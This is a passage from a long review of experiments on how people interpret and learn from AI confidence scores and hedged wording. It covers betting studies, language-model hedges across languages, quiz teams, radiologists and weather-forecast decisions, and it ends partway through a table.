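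$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.6 - 0.46 \times 0.81 = 0.23, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = 0.6 - 0.05 \times 0.81 \times 1.39 = 0.54$$

The next time she sees a score of 80%, she gives the answer a 73% chance of being right. For a score of 50%, her estimate falls from 65% to 56%.

If the AI then gives a right answer with 90% confidence, the main effect is that her sensitivity, which has a learning rate of 0.55 after a right answer, rises to 0.78. Her baseline trust also recovers slightly, to 0.29. She now believes an 80% score about as much as she did at the start, but a 50% score much less. Over many trials, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in this group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group.

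Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every group except the reversed one, still far below the ideal of 8. Based on the overconfident group's average values, its members ended up treating an answer as more likely right than wrong once its score passed about 66%, whereas the best cut-off was about 73%. They had corrected most of the bias but were still inclined to accept answers scored at 70%, which were right only a quarter of the time.

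The model also estimates how people read scores before they have used the system. Its fitted starting values imply that people read 80% as 83%, close to face value, but read 20% as 41%. People apparently didn't believe the AI when it rated its own answer as probably wrong. However, the model has no term for people's own judgment of the dots, so it can't distinguish relying on that judgment from ignoring the scores.

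The model matched people's decisions on 75% of trials, but it infers their beliefs from yes-or-no answers. It assumes that someone who is 70% sure the AI is right will accept its answer 70% of the time. To the model, a person who always chose the likelier option would look much surer than they were. Asking participants for a probability on some trials would show how much of the rise in sensitivity reflects stronger beliefs.

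In the reversed group, people who learnt the pattern ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, and the others ended at 0.01. On average, those who failed to learn had stopped treating high confidence as a sign of accuracy but hadn't learnt that it signalled error. The researchers attribute the difference to learning rates, which after a wrong answer were about 30 times higher for learners (0.50, compared with 0.015). But they sorted people by their late accuracy, so the learners were bound to have higher learning rates, and the comparison doesn't explain why some people learn faster.

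### Betting after confident mistakes

A betting experiment appears to contradict this account of quick adaptation. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, along with its confidence in each. The questions were invented so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, then saw the outcome and won or lost their stake.

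A control group of 39 people saw ordinary items throughout. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary items, then five on which the AI was wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. The control group bet seven cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly. The group that saw the confident errors bet five cents and judged 78% correctly. After the errors, it earned about 4.0 cents per item, compared with the control group's 5.2.

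The researchers also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to item 40 | Average bet, after item 40 | Correct judgements, up to item 40 | Correct judgements, after item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
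| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect. After five or more such errors, people's judgements improved again late in the session, but their bets hardly rose. The group with five errors was right on 90% of the last 20 items, almost as often as the control group. The 78% reported for the whole session probably includes the five misleading items.

People in this group could therefore read the scores nearly as well as before, but they bet less on their judgements. If bet sizes didn't depend on whether the judgement was right, smaller bets account for about four-fifths of the difference in expected earnings over those last 20 items. Betting less lowered their expected earnings because someone who is right 90% of the time would earn most on average by betting the full ten cents every time.

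Dhuliawala and colleagues use bet size to measure trust in the AI. But participants bet on their own judgement, so someone certain that the AI was wrong should also have bet ten cents. A small bet therefore means that a person is unsure how to interpret the AI's answer and score, not that they think the AI is usually wrong.

Another 40 people saw five answers that were right although the AI's confidence was only 10% to 40%. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but they earned only 4.2 cents per item afterwards, almost as little as that group. Underconfidence may damage trust less than overconfidence but reduce users' earnings nearly as much.

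Distrust also spread from one topic to the other. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions about that topic and by 0.53 cents on questions about the other.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The ordinary items in the betting game were not calibrated, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them that. Right answers had scores from 45% to 85% and wrong ones from 20% to 55%, so every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The paper's appendix gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, as 0.29 for the control group and 0.28 for the group with five confident errors (it prints them as percentages, but they are fractions). The errors that changed people's betting therefore did not increase ECE.

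A user who knew exactly how the scores worked would have been right on about 91% of the ordinary items, and the control group was right on 92%. So in this experiment too, people had learnt to read a badly calibrated scale after getting the same kind of immediate feedback.

The AI's faults differed between the experiments. In the dots task, the meaning of a score never changed, so every outcome helped people interpret the next score. In the betting game, the AI made a burst of errors without explanation and then stopped. Participants could not know that the fault had gone, so some lasting caution was reasonable. The log-odds model gives most weight to recent outcomes, so under it the effect of five errors should fade as correct predictions accumulate. The small bets 40 items later would need another explanation, such as a belief that the fault might return.

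The results also depend on what a study measures. The dots task couldn't have detected this kind of caution, because participants earned a cent for being right and had no stake to reduce. If the betting study had recorded only people's judgements, it would have shown a substantial recovery.

The claim that trust does not recover is also based on short sessions, which lasted 6.7 minutes on average. People who use a system for months might regain their trust in it, or they might stop using it after a bad first week.

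People react to human advisers in a similar way. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* cites earlier evidence that when people know how accurate advisers are, they penalise those who were confident and wrong. Displays that exaggerate an AI's confidence risk the same reaction, because they show high confidence in more of its wrong answers.

### How much feedback people need

People learn what a score means only if they find out whether the predictions were right. Participants in the city-photograph experiment, who had no feedback on their answers, mostly failed to notice a ten-point bias. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked to AI advisers repeatedly. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people as well as one that had always been correct.

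The size of the bias also affects how quickly users can notice it. In the dots task, overconfident predictions scored at 70% were right 26% of the time, which a user could notice after a few trials. If predictions scored at 80% were right 70% of the time, a careful observer would need about 140 outcomes at that score to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A real system spreads its predictions over many scores, so most users would have to see many more than 140 predictions to collect that many at 80%.

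Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct the scores, designers may be able to use less well calibrated systems without making decisions worse. Their results support this when the biases are large and stable and feedback is immediate. They acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were delayed or missing. An engineer with the same outcome data can usually correct the scores once for everyone, so users avoid the early mistakes they would make while learning.

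### Learning to be less certain

Repeated exposure to an AI's probabilities can also change how certain people are when they work alone. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman and colleagues measured this with the white blood cells described earlier. The 300 novices first estimated the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer, and saw the correct answer after each estimate. They then judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each one instead of the correct answer. Finally, they judged cells with no AI or feedback, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

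Each group had 100 people. One group saw the model's original, overcautious probabilities, another saw the recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast". The table compares people's own judgements before and after practising with the AI, using the calibration and resolution terms of the Brier score.

| What people saw | Calibration error, before → after | Resolution, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
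|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Labels only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Only the original probabilities clearly improved people's calibration, although they matched the model's accuracy less closely than the recalibrated probabilities did. The calibration error was 0.036 for the original probabilities and 0.005 for the recalibrated ones.

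The novices' main fault was giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Given that half the cells were blasts, the figures in the table imply an initial Brier score slightly above 0.25 in every group, which is worse than the 0.25 people would have scored by answering 50% every time. After practice, the score was about 0.22 in the group that saw the original probabilities and still above 0.25 in the other two.

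A straight line in log-odds also describes this change, but here it relates people's stated probabilities to the true frequencies. A slope below 1 means people are too certain. In the group with the original probabilities, the slope rose from 0.29 before practice to 0.55 afterwards. Leaving aside a small general bias, when these novices said 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time before practice and about 77% afterwards.

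Participants had not learnt which cells they could be more certain about. Resolution and accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups, within the uncertainty of the estimates. After Hegeman and colleagues corrected each person's probabilities for general overconfidence, the judgements had become only slightly more informative, and the improvement was no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen labels. People seem to have copied the general caution of the AI's probabilities by moving their answers towards 50%.

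The cautious display helped because these novices were overconfident. It could easily harm learners who already doubt themselves too much. The AI's varying probabilities may not have been necessary. Novices might have learned the same lesson from a display that gave every prediction the same moderate confidence, but the experiment didn't include one. The test came right after practice, so the benefit may not last.

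### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

In the earlier study of self-confidence by Li and colleagues, a well-calibrated AI had the opposite effect on most participants. The 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, stating their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right on about 64% of questions.

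While people worked with the AI, the gap between their average self-confidence and the AI's confidence shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. When they went back to working alone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse.

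The drift did not clearly depend on whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made every decision while they watched. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the drift, and in the final stage that group's gap was no longer significantly different from its starting size.

Everyone in the experiment saw an AI with about 80% confidence, so there was no comparison group working without one. Most people were less confident than the AI, so practice alone could also have narrowed the gap between their confidence and the AI's by making them more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident. But people with unusually high confidence in one stage would tend to be closer to average in the next, even without the AI's influence.

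The blood-cell study is stronger evidence that people copy an AI's level of certainty, because it randomly assigned people to more and less certain versions of the same model. But it found this effect only towards more cautious answers. The very certain version didn't make novices' answers more extreme, perhaps because nearly half of those answers were already 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

Misplaced self-confidence can affect how people use the AI's advice. Among the 90 people in the income experiment who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence more often stuck with a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34). They gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones less often (−0.23), but their final decisions were still slightly less accurate (−0.22). These are only correlations, so other differences between people may contribute. Li and colleagues'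 explanation is that most of the poorly calibrated people had become too sure of themselves, so they kept their own answers even when the AI could have corrected them.

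## Experiments with answers from language models

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's confidence appeared as a number or a short label beside its answer. Language models usually answer in sentences, with any uncertainty in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" or "it may be". To check whether these phrases are calibrated, researchers must first assign each one a probability, and readers may disagree with the researchers or with one another about what that probability should be. Many answers contain no such phrase, but people still judge how likely those answers are to be right.

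### What a phrase stands for

If a model says "very likely" before answers that are right 70% of the time, it is calibrated for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 70% but overconfident for one who takes it to mean 85%.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases. They relied on "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%. These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" would then be only four judgements and may be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and "not sure" is far too large for that.

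Models may also use phrases such as "very likely" differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled earlier studies to estimate the probability people mean by each of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second set of probabilities to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were right.

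| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The fitted values look more like a rescaled ranking than success rates, because they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1 and "very likely" shares its value of 0.355 with two other phrases. That value therefore probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o is right only 36% of the time when it says "very likely". The order of the values is more informative. People take "very likely" as a stronger claim than "I think", but "I think" seems to have been the better sign of a right answer from GPT-4o. The researchers had given the model a list of phrases to use, so it might choose its words differently in ordinary conversation.

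A reader who took GPT-4o's confidence phrases at their usual meaning could be misled. Duan and colleagues measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUC of 0.41 when scored by the average values people gave them, so the wrong answers tended to sound slightly surer than the right ones.

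In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people score thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the scores. This let them calculate the ECE of a model's wording as a typical reader would understand it. For GPT-5 mini on a set of hard factual questions, ECE was 0.48 with an ordinary prompt and 0.34 when the prompt told the model to hedge if it was unsure. Both figures exclude questions the model declined to answer.

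On two other sets of questions, they compared GPT-5 mini's hedges with the percentages it gave when asked for a number.

| How GPT-5 mini expressed confidence | ECE on the two sets | AUC on the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging when unsure | 0.21 and 0.23 | 0.60 and 0.67 |
| Percentages on request | 0.32 and 0.33 | 0.74 and 0.79 |

The hedges were better calibrated than the percentages but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer could recalibrate the percentages, but recalibrating the hedges would not restore the distinctions they had lost. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested whether people relied on the answers.

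### Hedging and reliance

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, the best-known early experiment on hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied answers that opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should I Trust This?* that such hedges affected both people's reliance on the answers and their trust, and that the effects depended heavily on phrasing. In the first city-photograph experiment, by contrast, changing the AI's percentages changed people's behaviour but not their reported trust. This may be because readers can skip a number beside an answer more easily than the words "I'm not sure" at the start of it.

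An experiment of this kind shows the effect of hedging, which is different from the effect of calibration. If a model adds "I'm not sure" to all its answers, people may rely on it less, but the hedge won't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedging improves calibration only if it brings the confidence readers infer closer to how often the answers are right.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured reliance as a choice between accepting an answer and looking it up. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. They saw only the opening of a reply below each question, such as "I think it's...", without the answer.

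The researchers took most of these openings from language models' replies. People who reported an advanced command of the language had rated how certain each opening sounded. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used a strong phrase. They multiplied the two rates to get what they call overreliance risk.

| Language | People relied on strong phrases | GPT-4o was wrong when it used them | Overreliance risk |
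|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The participants in this experiment saw no answers, so none of them relied on a wrong one. The multiplication assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers equally often, which is plausible if they know nothing about the subject. If so, they would accept about two-thirds of GPT-4o's confident wrong answers in English and nearly four-fifths in Japanese. They would also accept the same share of its confident right answers, which made up 89% of the total in English. Whether this is too much reliance depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with the effort of looking the answer up.

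The risk for Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the risk for English. People's greater reliance on strong phrases accounts for a factor of 1.19 and GPT-4o's higher error rate for a factor of 1.32, so more of the difference comes from the model than from its readers. These figures cover only strongly worded answers, whose share of GPT-4o's output varies by language.

Differences between readers matter more for hedges. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, compared with 4% in English. This agrees with earlier findings by linguists that Japanese speakers routinely use weak phrases. People relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, presumably because a hedge that is partly politeness is a weaker sign of doubt. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones, although people relied less on strong phrases in German than in English.

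The researchers chose five weak phrases separately for each language, so some of the difference between languages could come from the particular phrases. Still, tuning a model's hedges on English readers and then translating them would be risky.

Rathi and colleagues varied the language and the strength of the wording. They did not vary calibration, and could not have, because the answers were missing. Their models do show that strong wording can be a poor indicator of accuracy. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, but two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or not.

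People relied most on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", even more than on replies that claimed certainty. Plain replies are also the most common kind, because models seldom express certainty or doubt unasked. The researchers had to prompt them to do so.

### What readers infer from a fluent answer

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Researchers can read off the probability it gives to answer "C" in a multiple-choice question and treat it as a kind of numerical confidence, even when the model's answer mentions none. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with what people inferred from the model's explanation of its answer.

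The experiments used multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and short-answer trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
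| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but readers' estimates reflected little of it. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, with ECE much higher for readers' estimates than for the models' internal confidence. Readers mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy.

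The amount of overestimation depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions so that low and high internal confidence were about equally common, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who assumes that a chatbot is right 80% of the time would greatly overestimate its accuracy on these questions, but might be about right for the ones people normally ask. The discrimination gap is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers.

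A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. The wording strongly affected readers' estimates, which rose with each step towards certainty. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Readers therefore seem to have taken length as a sign of quality.

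### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 30% could come with the words "I am sure". To estimate the effect of better wording, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. Among these judgements, both gaps were smaller than in the first experiment.

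This is closer to a test of calibration than the studies that varied only the amount of hedging, because it concerns which wording goes with which answer. But no participant used a model whose wording matched its confidence. The improvement also follows almost automatically if people respond to wording. Suppose Marta ignores the content and always answers 80% for "sure" and 40% for "not sure". Over the whole experiment, her estimates would not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because the wording was unrelated to accuracy. If the researchers keep only the matched cases, her estimates follow the model's internal confidence, and her AUC rises even though she answers the same way.

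The solid finding is that people take phrases such as "I am not sure" seriously enough for a model to convey its confidence in words. Such phrases could work better or worse in live use. People who found that "I am not sure" usually came before a mistake might learn to give it more weight, but they might also tire of a model that hedged often and go back to skimming.

Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. As in the census experiment, they knew too little to do better than the AI, and hedged wording can't make up for that lack of knowledge. If a model's answer to a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right, the other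 three options have an average chance of 20%, so a reader with no other knowledge should still choose the model's answer.

Outside the experiment, a reader can respond to "I am not sure" by looking the answer up or asking someone else. Rathi and colleagues offered this choice, but gave people no answers to judge. Combining the two designs would be a fairer test of whether calibrated wording improves decisions, because people could use the wording to decide which answers to check.

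### Quiz teams with several AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is one of the few studies of experts who wanted to win. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Before each round, a team picked two of 16 AI agents, which different people had built from language models. On some questions, the team gave its own answer, then saw each agent's answer, its confidence as a percentage and a written explanation before settling on a final answer. The stated confidence only weakly predicted whether teams switched answers.

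The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the teams' first answers and 59.4% for an agent picked at random. A researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer.

| Reason for the decision | Share of decisions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
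| The agents' confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teams gave up correct answers unusually often when both agents agreed on a wrong one. The last row is based on few decisions but fits the rest of the data. When the team and the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the stated confidence would have worked barely better than chance.

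The players were right to pay little attention to the confidence scores, because each agent produced them in its own way, and 90% from one could indicate a lower chance of being right than 80% from another. One agent gave "Willy Wonka" a score of 90% when the answer was Christ. On another clue, one agent gave a wrong answer 93% while the other gave the right answer 87%. People can learn to correct one system's scores if they see enough outcomes, but these teams would have had to learn a separate correction for each agent.

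The players learned which agents to believe. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the later rounds. The best signs that an answer was right were coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Quotations and repeated words, like longer explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, make an answer look well supported whether or not it is.

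On other questions, the agents could answer by themselves, and a team could only decide in advance whether to mute them. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting than they would have by leaving the agents on. Together, the teams gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained, although they made 73% of their decisions too late. They had no confidence score for the coming question, so they judged each agent mainly by its recent accuracy.

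Nobody varied calibration or hedging in these matches, so the weak link between confidence and switching doesn't show that people ignore calibrated scores. Ignoring these particular scores would have been sensible. The paper's recommendation to improve calibration across models seems reasonable, but whether teams would then use the scores is untested.

### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

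Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about house plants, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants saw a sign of high or low confidence with it. The sign was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree". People rated the answer, learnt whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

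People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, almost the same as the difference between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). People who saw a sign of low confidence still rated the answer as more accurate than not on average.

The effect looks weaker than that of "I am not sure" in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The position of the hedge probably does not explain the difference, because confidence expressed within the answer did not do clearly better here than a label below it. More likely, people who read 40 answers with different degrees of certainty notice the contrast, while someone who sees a single screenshot has nothing to compare it with. Regular users of a chatbot also see many answers, so they can make the comparison.

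Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of confidence indicator no longer affected their trust, but correctness had a large effect, of 1.9 standard deviations. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes are especially damaging and that cautious indicators may be safer. But high confidence had also raised people's first ratings, which could explain part of the larger fall. The evidence that confidence mattered more for wrong answers than for right ones was also thin, since this difference explained about 0.1% of the variation in how trust changed.

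The design crosses confidence with correctness but does not vary calibration, for the same reason as in the logic-puzzle experiment. People only rated the answers and did not have to act on them. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the researchers collected the data in June 2025 with prepared screenshots, so it provides little evidence about how people use current models. A direct test would give two groups the same answers from a current model, worded to match the model's confidence for one group and to overstate it for the other. It would then record which answers people accept and which they check.

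Such a test would also have to establish what people think the confidence refers to. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. The confusion is understandable, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a rain forecast, often makes many claims. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check too little even if the chatbot is right exactly 85% of the time.

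## Evidence from professionals and from public forecasts

Most participants in the experiments so far were online volunteers working on invented tasks for small payments. Professionals have training, and often know things about a case that the model doesn't, so they might use an AI's probabilities better than these volunteers. Evidence on radiologists comes from a large experiment and from records of everyday hospital work. The main experiments on weather forecasts used students, but gave them realistic forecasts and a decision that road managers face.

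### Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019, which gave the probability of each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in the centre of the chest.

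Radiologists gave their own probability for each condition on a slider. The slider was marked with phrases from radiology reports, such as "unlikely" for 30% to 50%. They also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how far each person's probability moved.

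Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. By those answers, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants and had an AUC of 0.85. An ideal user who combined its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. It made them more accurate when the AI's probability for a condition was near zero, but less accurate when that probability was in the middle of the scale. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

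### A quarter of the weight

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probabilities with those of a rational user who had the same information. They described the radiologists' behaviour with the equation

$$\text{log-odds with AI} = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

where the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For a rational user, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to the user's own reading. The version that best fitted the radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88. It also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

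Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by ten. If the two had used separate evidence, the correct probability would be 71%, but the fitted equation gives only 35%. If the AI mostly saw what the radiologist had already seen, its prediction might justify only doubling the odds. The correct probability would then be 33%, close to the fitted 35%, because the radiologist's two mistakes would almost cancel out.

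Ignoring the overlap can also move people in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure of a condition and the AI gives it 40%. On its own, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition, because 40% is high compared with the average patient. But it may be unusually low for an X-ray that looks so clear to the radiologist, who should then become less sure. The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction was misleading in this way in 22.5% of readings, and that seeing it made the radiologists' probabilities less accurate in those cases.

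*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studies how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations. It, too, found that people gave AI advice too little weight, so the problem isn't limited to these radiologists.

### Scores that may have been too high

The radiology experiment did not vary the AI's calibration, and its main results don't report it. A table in the appendix suggests that the AI's probabilities were too high. In the largest part of the experiment, they averaged about 31%, while the panel judged the two main conditions to be present in about 15% of cases. If the 31% covers the same two conditions, the expected calibration error was at least 0.16, close to that of the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested.

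Inflated scores could explain part of the harm. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although a rational user would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists neglecting the overlap, but people who believed inflated scores would also have raised their estimates. The researchers leave open whether radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood the AI's predictions.

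The difference could easily have changed decisions. From the follow-up recommendations, the researchers estimated that the typical radiologist considered a missed condition twice as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist with that view would recommend follow-up when the chance of the condition exceeds one in three. A score of 40% is above that threshold, but if the real chance is 20%, the patient is below it. Showing half the radiologists recalibrated scores from the same model would test this explanation. Recalibration should remove any harm from inflated scores, but it would not help radiologists allow for the overlap.

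The main measure of accuracy also penalizes justified uncertainty. It is the gap between the stated probability and the panel's answer, counted as 1 or 0. The radiologists' average gap was 0.22, but answering 0% for every patient would have given a gap of only 0.15 without ever finding anything. A radiologist who moves from 0% to a justified 20% therefore scores worse on average. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because follow-up decisions also got worse when the AI was uncertain, and the simulated rational user improved on the same measure.

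### Opinions of the AI and who benefited

In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. The survey was not a full trust questionnaire, but these answers suggest much more reliance on the AI than the radiologists showed when they gave its evidence a quarter of its proper weight.

About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which ones would. However, Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists who were themselves better calibrated, meaning they had a more accurate idea of their own accuracy, gained more from the AI.

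Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case. If missing a cloudy area in the lungs is very harmful, then under their best policy the AI alone decides about half of the cases, and a radiologist who doesn't see its probabilities decides most of the others. This policy is based on how radiologists responded to one set of scores, and they might have responded better to calibrated ones.

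Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the results, because the participants were as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. But no patient's treatment depended on the participants' answers, and they had not used this AI for long.

### Deciding whether to salt the roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested whether people make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments more fully. In the first experiment, psychology students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast, rated their trust in it from 1 to 5, and chose whether to salt the roads.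 Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting cost $6,000 if it froze, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Students who managed their budget well earned a few real dollars.

One group saw only the temperature. The others also saw the probability of frost, the same figure as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice on whether to salt. The probabilities were calibrated because LeClerc generated each night's temperature from a distribution that matched the stated chance of frost. The experiment therefore compares calibrated probabilities with none, and can't show what effect miscalibrated ones would have had.

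For half of the nights, LeClerc raised the typical error of the temperature forecasts from 3.3°F to 6.5°F and adjusted the chance of frost to match, so the probabilities remained calibrated.

The table covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The shortfall is how much more their decisions cost per night than the best possible decisions, with costs calculated from the chance of frost rather than whether it froze. The last two columns cover nights with small errors and a chance of frost close to 17%.

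| Forecast | Shortfall, small errors | Shortfall, large errors | Trust (1–5) | Salted when not worthwhile | Didn't salt when worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
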